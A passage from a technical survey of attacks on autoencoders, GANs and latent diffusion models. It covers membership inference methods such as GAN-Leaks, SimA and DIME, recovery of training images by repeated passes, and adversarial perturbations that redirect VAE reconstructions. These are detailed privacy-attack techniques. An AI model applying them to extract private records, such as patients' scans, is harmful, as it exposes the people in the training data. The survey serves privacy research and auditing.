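| Chosen codes | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Decoder or generator weights | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Discriminator, or encoder and decoder | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Access to the full weights improved attacks most against the two models with an encoder. Chen and colleagues attribute these models' vulnerability to their training objective, which explicitly rewards accurate reconstruction of the training data. When attackers had only samples, these models were no easier to attack than the GANs.

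The gap between attacks that use chosen codes and attacks that use the weights is partly due to the number of iterations each search was allowed. Chen and colleagues stopped the search without gradients after 10 iterations but allowed 1,000 for the search with gradients, which they note still took much less computation. An attacker without gradients who sent many more queries might close some of the gap.

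Having the encoder can't make an attacker worse off, because anyone with both halves of the VAE can ignore the encoder and run the decoder search. The attack that used the encoder scored lower (0.90) than the one that didn't (0.94), but this must be because it had no calibration. The table therefore doesn't show how much an encoder adds once the attacker has the decoder. It probably saves computing time, because the encoder supplies a good starting code in a single pass.

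These results also depend on the training data. In the main comparison, the training set held every photograph of each chosen person, which makes members easier to spot. When Chen and colleagues chose photographs at random, the uncalibrated AUC against VAEGAN with the weights fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.61. The size of the training set mattered more in their attacks on MEDGAN, a generator of patient records that includes an autoencoder. With 256 patients in the training set, the calibrated AUC was 0.63 from samples and 0.81 with the weights. With 8,192 patients, it was 0.51 and 0.55. Chen and colleagues reported only AUC, not TPR at a low FPR.

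### Whether the loss alone is enough

Chen and colleagues noted that access to the weights had barely helped attackers against classifiers but made a large difference against generators. The likely explanation is that an attacker can already get the loss on a record from a classifier's confidence scores, but needs more than a generator's samples to estimate it.

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) had argued in *White-box vs Black-box* that the loss is all an attacker needs. They assume that training is partly random and produces a set of weights $\theta$ with probability

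$$P(\theta\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\propto \exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,x_i)\Big)$$

where $\ell(\theta,x_i)$ is the loss on training record $x_i$ and the temperature $T$ sets how random training is. Weights that fit the training records well are more likely, and nothing else about the weights matters.

Now compare the probability of the observed weights if record $x$ was in the training set with their probability if it was not. The two sums differ by a single term, $\ell(\theta,x)$, and the rest cancels except for a constant that does not depend on the observed weights. For a given set of other training records, the log-odds that $x$ is a member are

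$$\frac{\tau(x)-\ell(\theta,x)}{T}+\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of candidates that are members, and $\tau(x)$ is roughly the loss on $x$ of a typical model trained without it. Suppose $\tau(x)=0.40$, the observed loss is 0.10, $T=0.1$ and half the candidates are members. The log-odds that $x$ is a member are then 3, a probability of about 95%. An attacker who does not know the other training records averages this probability over what they might be.

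This formula depends on the weights only through the loss on $x$, so an attacker who can measure that loss and estimate $\tau(x)$ does as well as one who has every parameter. In *GAN-Leaks*, Chen and colleagues use a reference model to estimate $\tau(x)$, and they justify this calibration with the same assumption about the weights.

For autoencoders, the result applies only to attackers who can compute the loss. An attacker who can run both the encoder and the decoder can measure the reconstruction error, but one who has only samples cannot, so the argument is consistent with the large gains in the table. A VAE's loss also includes the KL term, which an attacker can calculate only from the encoder's means and standard deviations, so the reconstructions alone are not enough to compute the full loss.

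Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) challenged the assumption about the weights in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* The formula fits a training method that adds carefully chosen noise and shrinks its steps towards zero. Developers usually train with stochastic gradient descent, taking a finite number of steps that do not shrink to zero. Suri and colleagues worked out the best possible attack on models trained this way, assuming that the loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum and that removing one record barely changes its shape there.

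Their optimal score includes the loss, but it also includes terms built from

$$H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta,x)$$

where $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$ with respect to the weights and $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves around the minimum. The product estimates how far, and in which direction, the single record $x$ would move the weights. One term in the score measures the size of that shift. Another measures how well it lines up with the pull of the other training records. Computing either one requires the weights.

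They compared their attack, which uses the weights, with the one Carlini and colleagues proposed, which doesn't. The latter compares a record's loss with its loss under many reference models, here 127. For a classifier of shopping records, the attack with the weights had an AUC of 0.703, compared with 0.644 for the attack without them. Its true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate was 13.7%, compared with 4.7%. On clothing images, the true positive rates were 4.1% with the weights and 3.0% without. At telling odd digits from even ones, the attack without the weights was slightly better, at 2.8% compared with 2.6%.

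The attack of Suri and colleagues also requires every other record in the training set. It gets much worse without them, so they present it as a tool for developers to audit their own models. To check whether these records explained the attack's advantage, they gave them to loss-based attacks too, using a smaller version of the shopping data. The best of these reached an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.791 for the attack with the weights. The weights therefore seem to hold information that the loss lacks, at least in very small classifiers, since the largest network in the main comparison had 32 hidden neurons.

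This has not changed common practice. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still treats attacks without the weights as nearly as good as attacks with them, citing the 2019 argument. Neither Sablayrolles and colleagues nor Suri and colleagues tested an autoencoder. The weights probably add little for an attacker who can already compute a well-calibrated reconstruction error but does not have the rest of the training set.

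### Recovering whole images by repeated passes

Membership inference can only confirm a record that the attacker already has. Some autoencoders also allow an attacker to recover training records they have never seen. The function $f(x)=D(E(x))$ represents one pass through the encoder and decoder. If the network reconstructs a training record $r$ perfectly, then $f(r)=r$, and $r$ is a fixed point. It is also an attractor if repeatedly applying $f$ to any nearby starting point converges to $r$.

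A simple example is

$$f(x)=r+0.5\,(x-r)$$

Each pass halves the distance to $r$, so ten passes shrink it by a factor of $2^{10}=1{,}024$. An attacker who starts from random noise and repeatedly feeds the output back into the autoencoder ends up with a nearly exact copy of $r$. If each pass multiplied the distance by 1.1 instead of 0.5, ten passes would multiply it by about 2.6.

In many dimensions, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of $f$ at $r$ play the role of this factor. A fixed point is an attractor if every eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value, and it cannot be one if any eigenvalue is above 1. Eigenvalues describe many passes, whereas the singular values discussed earlier describe a single pass, and the two can disagree. Take the Jacobian

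$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&10\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, yet one pass turns a displacement of $(0,\,0.01)$ into $(0.1,\,0.005)$, which is about ten times longer. After ten passes it is a fifth of its original length, and it keeps shrinking.

An autoencoder can reconstruct its data perfectly without creating attractors. The function $f(x)=x$ does this, because all its eigenvalues are exactly 1 and repeated passes leave every input unchanged. But Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2020) found in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* that ordinary training tends to produce attractors if the network is large enough to fit its training data almost exactly. They proved this for some networks with one training record and specially chosen starting weights. In one worked case the largest eigenvalue was 0.263. They also proved that infinitely many other weights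 would fit the same record without making it an attractor, so the effect comes from the training method and not just from the fit.

Their largest demonstration on colour photographs used a 10-layer network and 500 images of 64 by 64 pixels. They confirmed from the eigenvalues at each training image that all 500 were attractors. They then ran the network repeatedly from 60,000 starting points (40,000 unseen photographs and 20,000 images of random noise) and found no other attractors. Other networks stored 2,000 handwritten digits and 1,000 black-and-white photographs. Larger networks stored more. With 512 neurons per layer, a 6-layer network stored 12 of 100 digits and a 31-layer network stored 99.

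Checking the eigenvalues requires the weights, but an attacker can recover the images just by submitting their own inputs and getting the reconstructions back. Removing public access to the weights would not stop this attack, though limiting queries might.

However, these conditions are far from normal use. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained until the mean squared error fell to $10^{-8}$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical error is about a fortieth of the step between adjacent pixel values in an ordinary image file. Such a close fit usually requires a latent code with more numbers than there are training records. The 16,384-number code in the earlier example would be too short for a training set of millions of photographs.

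Repeated passes through a normally trained autoencoder can also converge to a stable output, or attractor, but an attacker can't assume that it is a training record. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025) treats memorized records as one kind of attractor, while others reflect regions where the data are dense. Its experiments started from noise, used no data, and recovered attractors that revealed some of the semantic content stored in large vision models.

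### Restoring damaged training images

If the attacker starts from a damaged copy of a training image, such as a photograph with parts blacked out, plain repetition uses the intact pixels only in the first pass. The output may then drift to a different training image. In *How Much Training Data is Memorized in Overparameterized Autoencoders?*, Abitbul and Dar (2023) developed a method that uses the intact pixels in every pass.

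They treat the task as an inverse problem, which means working backwards from a damaged result to the original. Let $y$ be the damaged image, with missing pixels set to zero. The attacker does not know which pixels are missing, since a zero could also be a genuinely black pixel. The method keeps a running estimate of the original image and a running guess about which pixels are intact:

1. Run the autoencoder on the current estimate, which moves it towards the training images.
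2. Pull the pixels believed to be intact back towards their values in $y$, and leave the others as the autoencoder produced them.
3. Repeat these two steps, with a correction term that tracks how far they disagree, until the estimate settles.
4. Update the guess about which pixels are intact, and start again from step 1 until the estimate stops changing.

In step 2, an intact pixel becomes a weighted average, $(y_i+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}v_i)/(1+\tfrac{\gamma}{2})$, where $v_i$ is the autoencoder's value after the correction and $\gamma$ sets the weight on $v_i$. In step 4, a pixel counts as missing if its estimate is negative or more than twice its value in $y$. For example, a pixel with an estimate of 0.6 counts as missing if its value in $y$ is 0, but as intact if that value is 0.5.

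Like plain repetition, this method only requires running the autoencoder, so the attacker needs many queries but not the weights. The attacker also needs a damaged copy of the image, so the method is most relevant to redacted or partly leaked records.

Abitbul and Dar first tested the method on networks trained to an error of $10^{-8}$. One was a U-Net, which has an encoder, a decoder and shortcuts that bypass the code, trained on 50 photographs of house numbers. With one pattern of missing pixels, the method restored 78% of the training images almost exactly, compared with 4% for plain repetition. A general-purpose tool for filling in missing parts of images restored none, even though it was given the locations of the missing pixels.

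The method also worked on less overfitted models. Abitbul and Dar trained a 20-layer network on 25,000 small photographs and stopped at an error of $10^{-4}$, ten thousand times higher than for the more overfitted models. They counted an image as approximately recovered if its mean squared error was below $5\times10^{-4}$, which is an error of about 6 on a 0–255 scale for a typical pixel. Depending on the pattern of missing pixels, the new method recovered 45% to 57% of the training images, compared with 1% to 8% for plain repetition. When the attacker knew which pixels were missing, the new method recovered 76% to 84%.

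A network could also restore such images because it has learned what photographs generally look like, without having memorized any. To test this, Abitbul and Dar tried the method on images from outside the training set. It restored none almost exactly, and it approximately restored some (2 of 600) for only one combination of network and damage. But they ran this check on the most overfitted networks, and a less overfitted network may be better at filling in unfamiliar images, so the check does not show how much of the 45% to 57% comes from memorization. They found that recovery fails altogether once a model's training error is high enough.

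### Reconstruction from the weights alone

In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Vardi and colleagues (2022) reconstructed training images from the weights of small image classifiers alone. If a two-class classifier keeps training long after it labels every record correctly, theory predicts that its weights approach a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training record near the boundary between the classes. The attacker starts with random images and coefficients, then adjusts both until the sum matches the known weights. The method does not carry over directly to autoencoders, because the theory relies on a classification loss that keeps falling as the weights grow, and squared error does not behave this way. The closest mathematical result for autoencoders is weaker. In *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders*, Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues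 (2019) proved that a single-layer autoencoder with fewer training records than input values, trained from zero weights, turns every input into a combination of its training records. In the linear case, the weights show which combinations are possible, but many different sets of records would give the same weights. Deeper and heavily overfitted autoencoders are more exposed, because anyone with the weights can start from random noise, repeatedly feed the network's output back into it, and collect the training images it settles on. These results do not cover an autoencoder trained on a large dataset without heavy overfitting.

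## Membership leakage in diffusion models built on an autoencoder

In a latent diffusion model, the autoencoder and the diffusion network can each leak the data it was trained on. The earlier attacks exploit the autoencoder's reconstructions or samples. The attacks in this section mostly query the diffusion network with the code of a candidate record. Their success varies widely. One attack had an AUC of 0.56 against a public model trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and 0.94 against an image generator fine-tuned on 2,500 photographs. The autoencoder affects how much the diffusion network memorizes, even though the autoencoder's weights stay fixed while the diffusion network trains.

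### Which network trained on the record

If a hospital downloads a public image generator and fine-tunes only its diffusion network on 400 scans, the autoencoder's reconstruction error cannot show which scans the hospital used, because the autoencoder never trained on them. Conversely, if the original developer used a photograph to train only the autoencoder, querying the diffusion network would reveal nothing about that photograph.

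Experiments do not always separate leakage from the autoencoder and leakage from the diffusion network. For CIFAR-10 and CelebA, Rao and colleagues trained the VAE and the diffusion network on the same images, so attacks there may succeed partly because the encoder processes its training images differently from new ones. For ImageNet, they used a ready-made public autoencoder. For three other datasets, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model whose original training data did not include those datasets, so the leak in these tests must come from the diffusion network.

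### The SimA attack

A diffusion network receives a noisy code and a noise level $t$, and predicts the noise in the code. Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models*, proposed an attack called SimA that submits the candidate's code $z$ without adding any noise and measures the size of the prediction:

$$\text{SimA}(z,t)=\lVert\hat\varepsilon(z,t)\rVert$$

A small value suggests that the candidate is a member. The attack needs one query at a given noise level.

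The reason is easiest to see in a network that fits its training codes perfectly. Its prediction is

$$\hat\varepsilon(z,t)=\frac{z-a_t\,\mu_t(z)}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $a_t=\sqrt{1-\sigma_t^2}$ is the factor by which training shrinks a code before adding noise. The term $\mu_t(z)$ is a weighted average of the training codes, whose weights fall off quickly with distance from $z$.

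In an example where each code is a single number, the training codes are 2 and 5, and $\sigma_t=0.1$. For a member at 2, the weighted average is almost exactly 2, and the predicted noise is about 0.1. For a non-member at 2.3, the average is still about 2, but the predicted noise is 3.1.

Real networks only approximate this formula. At very low noise levels, their predictions between training codes are erratic, and at very high ones, every prediction points towards the overall average. Rao and colleagues found that members were easiest to tell apart from non-members from about $t=10$ to $t=300$ on a scale of 1,000.

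SimA can also mistake a non-member for a member if the non-member lies in the middle of several training records. With training records at −1 and 1, a candidate at 0 equals their average, so the predicted noise is zero. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) adds a term that estimates how widely the nearby training records are spread, using small random changes to the input. On CIFAR-10, its attack had a TPR of 47.2% at 1% FPR with 11 queries, compared with 16.1% for a version of SimA that averages 30 queries. The paper tests only diffusion models that work directly on pixels, so it does not measure how much the term helps in models with an autoencoder.

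These attacks require the attacker to submit inputs to the diffusion network and read its noise predictions. Anyone can do this with a published model, but not with a service that returns only finished images.

### Latent regularization and leakage

Rao and colleagues compared two public ImageNet models using the same 3,000 members and 3,000 non-members. SimA had an AUC of 0.90 and a TPR of 21.7% at 1% FPR against a model that generates pixels directly, but an AUC of 0.56 and a TPR of 2.0% at the same FPR against a latent diffusion model. None of the four other attacks they tried had an AUC above 0.57 on the latent model. They suggested that the autoencoder discards the fine pixel detail that a diffusion network would otherwise memorize.

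The two public models also differ in design, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the autoencoder. For a more controlled test, the researchers trained several VAEs on CIFAR-10 with different KL weights $\beta$, froze each one, and trained a diffusion network on its codes. Adding a small KL penalty raised the attack's AUC, but increasing it further steadily lowered the AUC. Image quality, measured by how closely the statistics of generated images match those of real ones, hardly changed until $\beta$ became much larger. Training the VAE against a discriminator also reduced the attack's success and improved image quality.

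Bozkurt and colleagues found that a strong KL penalty (a large $\beta$) made some VAEs memorize more of their own training data. Such a penalty could therefore reduce the leak from the diffusion network while increasing the leak from the autoencoder. The two studies used different networks and data, and neither measured both leaks in one system, so the net effect is unknown.

An autoencoder does not guarantee low leakage. Rao and colleagues attacked a latent diffusion model trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and got an AUC of 0.89, about the same as for a pixel model trained on as many images. They also trained a latent model on a small subset of ImageNet, where the SimA attack got an AUC of 0.70, well above its 0.56 on the public latent model. The two ImageNet tests used non-members from different sources, but training set size probably explains much of the gap.

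### Where the decoder stretches the latent space

In the later paper, Rao and colleagues asked whether the diffusion network memorizes some parts of the latent space more than others. They measured the geometry of the decoder with the pullback metric

$$G(z)=J_D(z)^\top J_D(z)$$

where $J_D(z)$ is the decoder's Jacobian at the code $z$. For a small step $dz$ in the latent space, $dz^\top G\,dz$ gives the squared length of the resulting change in the image. The metric therefore expresses distances between codes in terms of how different the decoded images are.

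Two quantities follow from $G$. The local distortion, $\sqrt{\det G}$, is the factor by which the decoder changes volume around a code. The influence of one latent dimension $i$ is the diagonal entry

$$G_{ii}=\left\lVert\frac{\partial D(z)}{\partial z_i}\right\rVert^2$$

This is the squared length of the image's change per unit change in that one number. In the earlier example, the decoder has $J_D=\text{diag}(10,\,0.1)$, so the metric is $\text{diag}(100,\,0.01)$. The influences are 100 and 0.01, while the local distortion is 1.

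Rao and colleagues computed the local distortion from the 20 largest singular values. To estimate the influences, they multiplied $J_D^\top$ by random vectors, squared each entry of the result and averaged the squares over eight draws. In the example, a random vector $(v_1,v_2)$ gives $(10v_1,\,0.1v_2)$, whose squared entries average 100 and 0.01 if $v_1$ and $v_2$ come from a standard normal distribution. Neither calculation uses the diffusion network.

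The researchers then sorted members and non-members together by local distortion, split them into four equal groups, and ran SimA on each group. Groups with higher distortion had higher AUCs. The gaps were large on CIFAR-10 and small on CelebA, where the decoder stretches the space around every face by about the same amount. On ImageNet, the order of the groups changed at around $t=70$, and AUC rose with distortion only at higher noise levels.

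These results are correlations, and distortion may partly be a proxy for visual complexity. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, images with more fine detail tended to have higher distortion, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.64. A detailed image may be easier to memorize simply because few other training images resemble it. On CelebA the correlation was −0.29, so fine detail and distortion are not interchangeable.

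### Dropping the least influential dimensions

SimA's score is the length of the predicted noise vector, and every latent dimension contributes to it. Rao and colleagues tested whether the dimensions with low influence only make the score noisier. For each image, they ranked the dimensions by influence, removed the lowest 40% from the vector and computed the length from the rest. As a control, they removed a random 40%. The TPR figures in the table are at 1% FPR.

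| Dataset | AUC, all dimensions | AUC, random 40% removed | AUC, least influential 40% removed | TPR, all dimensions | TPR, random 40% removed | TPR, least influential 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.891 | 0.864 | 0.913 | 19.9% | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| CelebA | 0.847 | 0.831 | 0.882 | 11.1% | 10.2% | 17.0% |
| ImageNet subset | 0.696 | 0.693 | 0.726 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 7.8% |
| Pokémon | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.948 | 20.4% | 18.0% | 52.0% |
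| COCO | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.969 | 29.8% | 28.1% | 49.4% |
| Flickr | 0.700 | 0.699 | 0.736 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 3.5% |

The last three rows are for Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on cartoon characters (Pokémon) or on everyday photographs (COCO and Flickr). Removing the least influential dimensions improved SimA on every dataset, while removing random ones usually made it slightly worse. The same filter also improved three other attacks on all six datasets. On the ImageNet subset, SimA had an AUC of 0.660 using only the most influential 10% of dimensions and 0.547 using only the least influential 10%.

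The gains in AUC are modest but consistent. The gains in TPR on the fine-tuned models look large, but the Pokémon test had only 417 non-members, so the threshold at 1% FPR depends on about four images. On that test, the filter also helped some attacks much more than others, with one attack's TPR rising only from 29.0% to 30.9%. The COCO figures are more reliable because that test had 2,500 non-members.

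Rao and colleagues also reported each attack at whichever noise level worked best on the test images, which a real attacker could not do without knowing which images were members. Do and Alabi chose the settings on half of the images and measured success on the other half. When they ran SimA on the same public CIFAR-10 pixel model that Rao and colleagues had attacked, the AUC was almost identical (0.904 compared with 0.905), but the TPR at 1% FPR was 14.1% instead of 35.9%. The latent results may be similarly optimistic at low FPRs, although the filtered and unfiltered scores both benefited from choosing the noise level this way.

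### Why a frozen decoder should not matter

The filter's success is surprising because the diffusion network learns from the codes alone. If the developer kept the same codes but attached a different decoder, the diffusion network would be the same and the influences would change.

The decoder can therefore be informative only because it was trained with the encoder that produced the codes. Rao and colleagues attribute the effect to how the autoencoder changes the data distribution. They also suggest that reconstruction gives influential dimensions a clearer training signal, but this does not fit a setup in which diffusion training involves no reconstruction.

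The KL penalty is a more plausible explanation, though still a conjecture. A dimension that matches the prior for every image incurs no penalty, so training tends to keep the dimensions that the decoder barely uses matched to the prior. These dimensions hold little information about any particular image, so the diffusion network has little to memorize in them. The KL penalty cannot be the complete explanation, because the filter also raised SimA's AUC by about three to four points on models with a discrete tokenizer, which has no KL penalty of this kind.

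Another experiment shows that attackers cannot treat codes like pixels. Ignoring fine detail when comparing images improves attacks on pixel models. But when Rao and colleagues decoded Stable Diffusion's predictions into images and applied the same technique, the AUC of one attack on the COCO model fell from 0.925 to 0.733.

### Fine-tuned models and original training data

The strongest results against latent diffusion models come from small training sets. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion for 15,000 steps on 416 Pokémon images, for 100,000 steps on 2,500 COCO images, and for 200,000 steps on 10,000 Flickr images. The attack was much weaker on the Flickr model, which had the largest training set and the fewest steps per image. The researchers used only image data and caution that the results may not carry over to text or tables.

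Fine-tuned models can also leak through an ordinary generation interface, without access to the diffusion network's predictions. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Noise as a Probe*, exploit the fact that Stable Diffusion's noise schedule leaves about 7% of the original signal's amplitude even at the highest noise level. Their attack has three steps:

1. Take the public model from which the target was fine-tuned and run its generation process backwards on the candidate image, which gives a starting noise that still carries traces of the image.
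2. Give this noise and the image's caption to the target model and let it generate an image.
3. Compare the result with the candidate, and treat a close match as a sign of membership.

The attack's best result was an AUC of 0.905 and a TPR of 21.8% at 1% FPR. It requires a service that lets the attacker choose the starting noise, and the target model must use the same latent space as the public model. Fine-tuning usually leaves the autoencoder unchanged, so the second condition is easy to meet.

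These findings reveal little about leakage from the much larger datasets on which developers first train such models. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, argue that tests on fine-tuned models exaggerate the risk, because fine-tuning makes a model memorize its new data unusually well. The 2025 papers offer little evidence on this point. In one test on Stable Diffusion's original training data, without the influence filter, Rao and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.637 and a TPR of 3.2% for SimA. An attack based on the training loss had an AUC of 0.374, well below chance, which suggests that the members and non-members differed in ways unrelated to membership.

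Qi and colleagues also blame the autoencoder for the failure of attacks that alter the candidate image slightly and check how the output changes. They argue that the encoder shrinks small changes to an image and the noise added during generation hides what remains. Part of their argument is that the encoder's Jacobian has a norm far below 1, but this proves little on its own, because multiplying every code by ten would make the Jacobian ten times larger without adding any information. Their experiment on Stable Diffusion v1.5 is better evidence. Altering the image produced almost no difference between members and non-members, while altering the caption separated them clearly.

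Their own attack therefore changes the caption rather than the image. It uses a language model to reword the candidate's caption in several ways, generates images from the new captions, and averages the scores of the outputs most similar to the candidate. If the generator memorized the image along with its caption, slightly reworded captions should still produce a similar image. The attack requires a caption and many generated images for each candidate, but no access to the autoencoder, the codes or the starting noise.

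## Input perturbations that change the reconstruction

An attacker who controls an autoencoder's input image can often make the decoder produce a damaged or completely different image by changing the input's pixels slightly. Most published attacks of this kind require the encoder's weights. Researchers reported in 2016 that autoencoders resisted such attacks much better than classifiers did. Later tests have weakened that finding, partly because some of the apparent resistance came from attackers' optimizers getting stuck.

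Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, describe two people who share a VAE so that they can send each other images as short latent codes. An attacker puts a picture of a kitten on a web page. The sender sees a kitten, encodes the picture and sends the code, but the receiver's decoder turns it into a request to send money to the attacker, who never touches the connection between the two people. Neural compression was still experimental at the time. The review *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026) describes such compression programs as parts of larger visual-processing systems and lists several attacks on them since 2023. An attacker can aim to ruin the reconstruction, manipulate the number of bits used to encode the image, or both.

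### Targeted and untargeted attacks

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks an original image $x$ and a target image $x_t$, and looks for a small change $\delta$ such that $x+\delta$ still looks like $x$ but its reconstruction looks like $x_t$. In an untargeted attack, there is no target image, and the attacker pushes the reconstruction of $x+\delta$ as far as possible from the reconstruction of $x$. Some papers on VAEs call these supervised and unsupervised attacks.

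In both cases the weights stay fixed. The attacker computes how the objective changes with each pixel, adjusts the pixels slightly in the direction that improves it, and repeats.

The attacker can keep the change small with a hard perturbation budget or with a penalty. A penalty adds $C\lVert\delta\rVert$ to the quantity the attacker minimizes, so a larger $C$ produces a smaller change. The best $C$ isn't known in advance, so the early studies tried dozens of values for each image. A penalty also works badly for untargeted attacks on the code. When Kos and colleagues tried one, the distance between the original and perturbed codes could always grow further, and the attack normally failed to produce a reasonable image.

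### Matching the target's latent code

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, attacked the latent code instead of the output:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\Delta\big(E(x+\delta),\,E(x_t)\big)+C\lVert\delta\rVert\qquad\text{subject to } L\le x+\delta\le U$$

Here $\Delta$ measures the distance between two codes, and $L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest valid pixel values. The attack has four steps:

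1. Encode the target image once and store its code.
2. Encode the original image plus the current change.
3. Measure the distance between the two codes and compute its gradient with respect to the pixels.
4. Adjust the change, keep all pixels within the valid range, and return to step 2.

If the two codes match exactly, the decoder produces the target's reconstruction, whatever the altered image looks like. The attacker doesn't need the decoder during the search, so publishing only the encoder is enough to allow this attack.

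For a plain autoencoder, Tabacof and colleagues used the ordinary Euclidean distance between codes. For VAEs, they found that the KL divergence between the encoder's two output distributions worked better. If the altered image has mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$ in one coordinate, and the target has $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$, that coordinate contributes

$$\ln\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_a}+\frac{\sigma_a^2+(\mu_a-\mu_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^2}-\frac12$$

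Suppose a coordinate's two means differ by 0.3 and its standard deviations are equal. The coordinate adds 4.5 to the KL divergence if the standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.045 if it is 1. The KL version therefore gives most weight to coordinates that the encoder sets precisely. It gives little weight to coordinates that are mostly noise, and the decoder has learned to tolerate variation in those.

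### Attacking the output directly

The more obvious objective compares the reconstruction with the target image:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\Delta\big(D(E(x+\delta)),\,x_t\big)+C\lVert\delta\rVert$$

Before attacking the code, Tabacof and colleagues tried to match the reconstruction to the target image directly, but this only blurred the reconstruction. They did not investigate why, but the use of pixel distance probably explains it. If a pixel is 1 in the original reconstruction and 0 in the target, the squared error is 1. An equal blend of the two images sets the pixel to 0.5, which reduces the error to 0.25. The optimizer can therefore remove three quarters of the error without producing an image that resembles the target, and may then find no small step that reduces the error further. The target's code, in contrast, is a single point that the decoder turns into a clear image.

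The failure did not prove that output attacks can't work. Kos and colleagues used a different output objective, based on the VAE's own training loss:

$$\min_{\delta}\;-\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x+\delta)}\big[\log p(\hat x_t|z)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x+\delta)\,\|\,p(z)\big)+C\lVert\delta\rVert$$

In this formula, $\hat x_t$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the target, the closest output to the target that the attacker can expect to get. The KL term keeps the code near the prior, where the decoder was trained. Kos and colleagues found this attack very successful on some data, and noted that the 2016 paper had not explained the exact setting in which the output attack failed.

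### Which changes move the code most

Like the decoder in the earlier Jacobian example, an encoder is more sensitive in some directions than in others. Take a linear encoder with two inputs and two code numbers:

$$E(x_1,x_2)=(8x_1,\;0.1x_2)$$

A change of 0.1 in $x_1$ moves the code by 0.8, while the same change in $x_2$ moves it by 0.01. An untargeted attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.1 should therefore put the whole change into $x_1$.

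A targeted attacker has less choice because the target determines how the code must change. If the target's code differs by 0.5 in the first number, the attacker needs a change of only 0.0625 in $x_1$. If it differs by 0.5 in the second number, the attacker needs a change of 5 in $x_2$, which is 80 times larger and probably visible in the image. This is one reason targeted attacks are harder and some targets are easier to reach than others.

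Khan and Storkey proved the general version for small Euclidean budgets. A VAE's code is random, so they averaged over the noise and obtained the matrix

$$G=J_\mu^\top J_\mu+J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma$$

where $J_\mu$ and $J_\sigma$ are the Jacobians of the encoder's mean and standard deviation. The best change points along the eigenvector of $G$ with the largest eigenvalue. In the linear example, with a constant standard deviation, $G$ is $\text{diag}(64,\,0.01)$ and the best direction is $x_1$. An attacker can therefore skip the repeated adjustments and take a single step along this eigenvector. Khan and Storkey did this to VAEs trained on digits, clothing and faces. The images looked almost unchanged, but their reconstructions differed markedly, and a larger step did more damage.

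The decoder can shrink a large shift in the code to almost nothing. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) therefore maximized the distance between the altered image's reconstruction and the original reconstruction, and called this the maximum damage attack. To find out how the damage arises, they passed the altered image to the part of the encoder that outputs the mean, the part that outputs the standard deviation, or both. On digits, clothing and small colour photographs, most of the damage came through the mean.

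### Three strategies compared

Kos and colleagues tested three targeted attacks on VAEGAN, which combines a VAE with a GAN. The classifier attack trains a new classifier on the latent codes, then looks for a change to the image that makes it output the wrong label. The output attack and the latent attack use the objectives above, and the latent attack uses Euclidean distance to compare codes. The table shows the average Euclidean length of the change and the time needed to make 1,000 altered images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

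| Attack | Change, MNIST | Time, MNIST | Change, SVHN | Time, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 277 s | 1.77 | 274 s |
| Output | 3.68 | 734 s | 2.36 | 895 s |
| Latent | 2.96 | 236 s | 2.80 | 242 s |

The output attack takes three to four times as long as the latent attack because it must run the decoder and backpropagate through it at every step.

The classifier attack was the worst at controlling the reconstruction, although on MNIST it cut the classifier's accuracy to 0% for nine of the ten target digits and to 2% for the other. The decoder often did not produce the target digit. When the target was a 4, none of the reconstructions passed as a 4 in the researchers' automatic check, and most looked like a 5. Kos and colleagues explain that the classifier sometimes gives a confident label to codes far from any the training data produced, and the decoder cannot turn such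 codes into plausible images. Fooling a network that takes the code as input is therefore easier than controlling the reconstruction.

On house numbers, the latent attack did far better than the output attack. When the target was an image of a zero, about 85 of 100 reconstructions were convincing zeros after the latent attack, compared with about 5 after the output attack. The latent attack also made larger changes to the images, which accounts for some of the gap. The autoencoder reconstructed 11 of 12 sampled altered images as zeros, but two of the 12 altered images already looked like zeros, and two more could pass for either a zero or the original digit.

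Kos and colleagues judged the two attacks equally good on MNIST, but part of their evidence is doubtful. In one comparison, the published success rates for the two attacks match to two decimal places for all 90 pairs of digits. The researchers say this is expected because both attacks had the same target images. But two different objectives would hardly ever produce exactly the same results, so one set may be a copy of the other.

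On celebrity faces, the output attack instead gave better reconstructions of the target with a smaller change (8.98 compared with 9.78). Neither objective is better in general, so testing a model with only one may underestimate how vulnerable it is.

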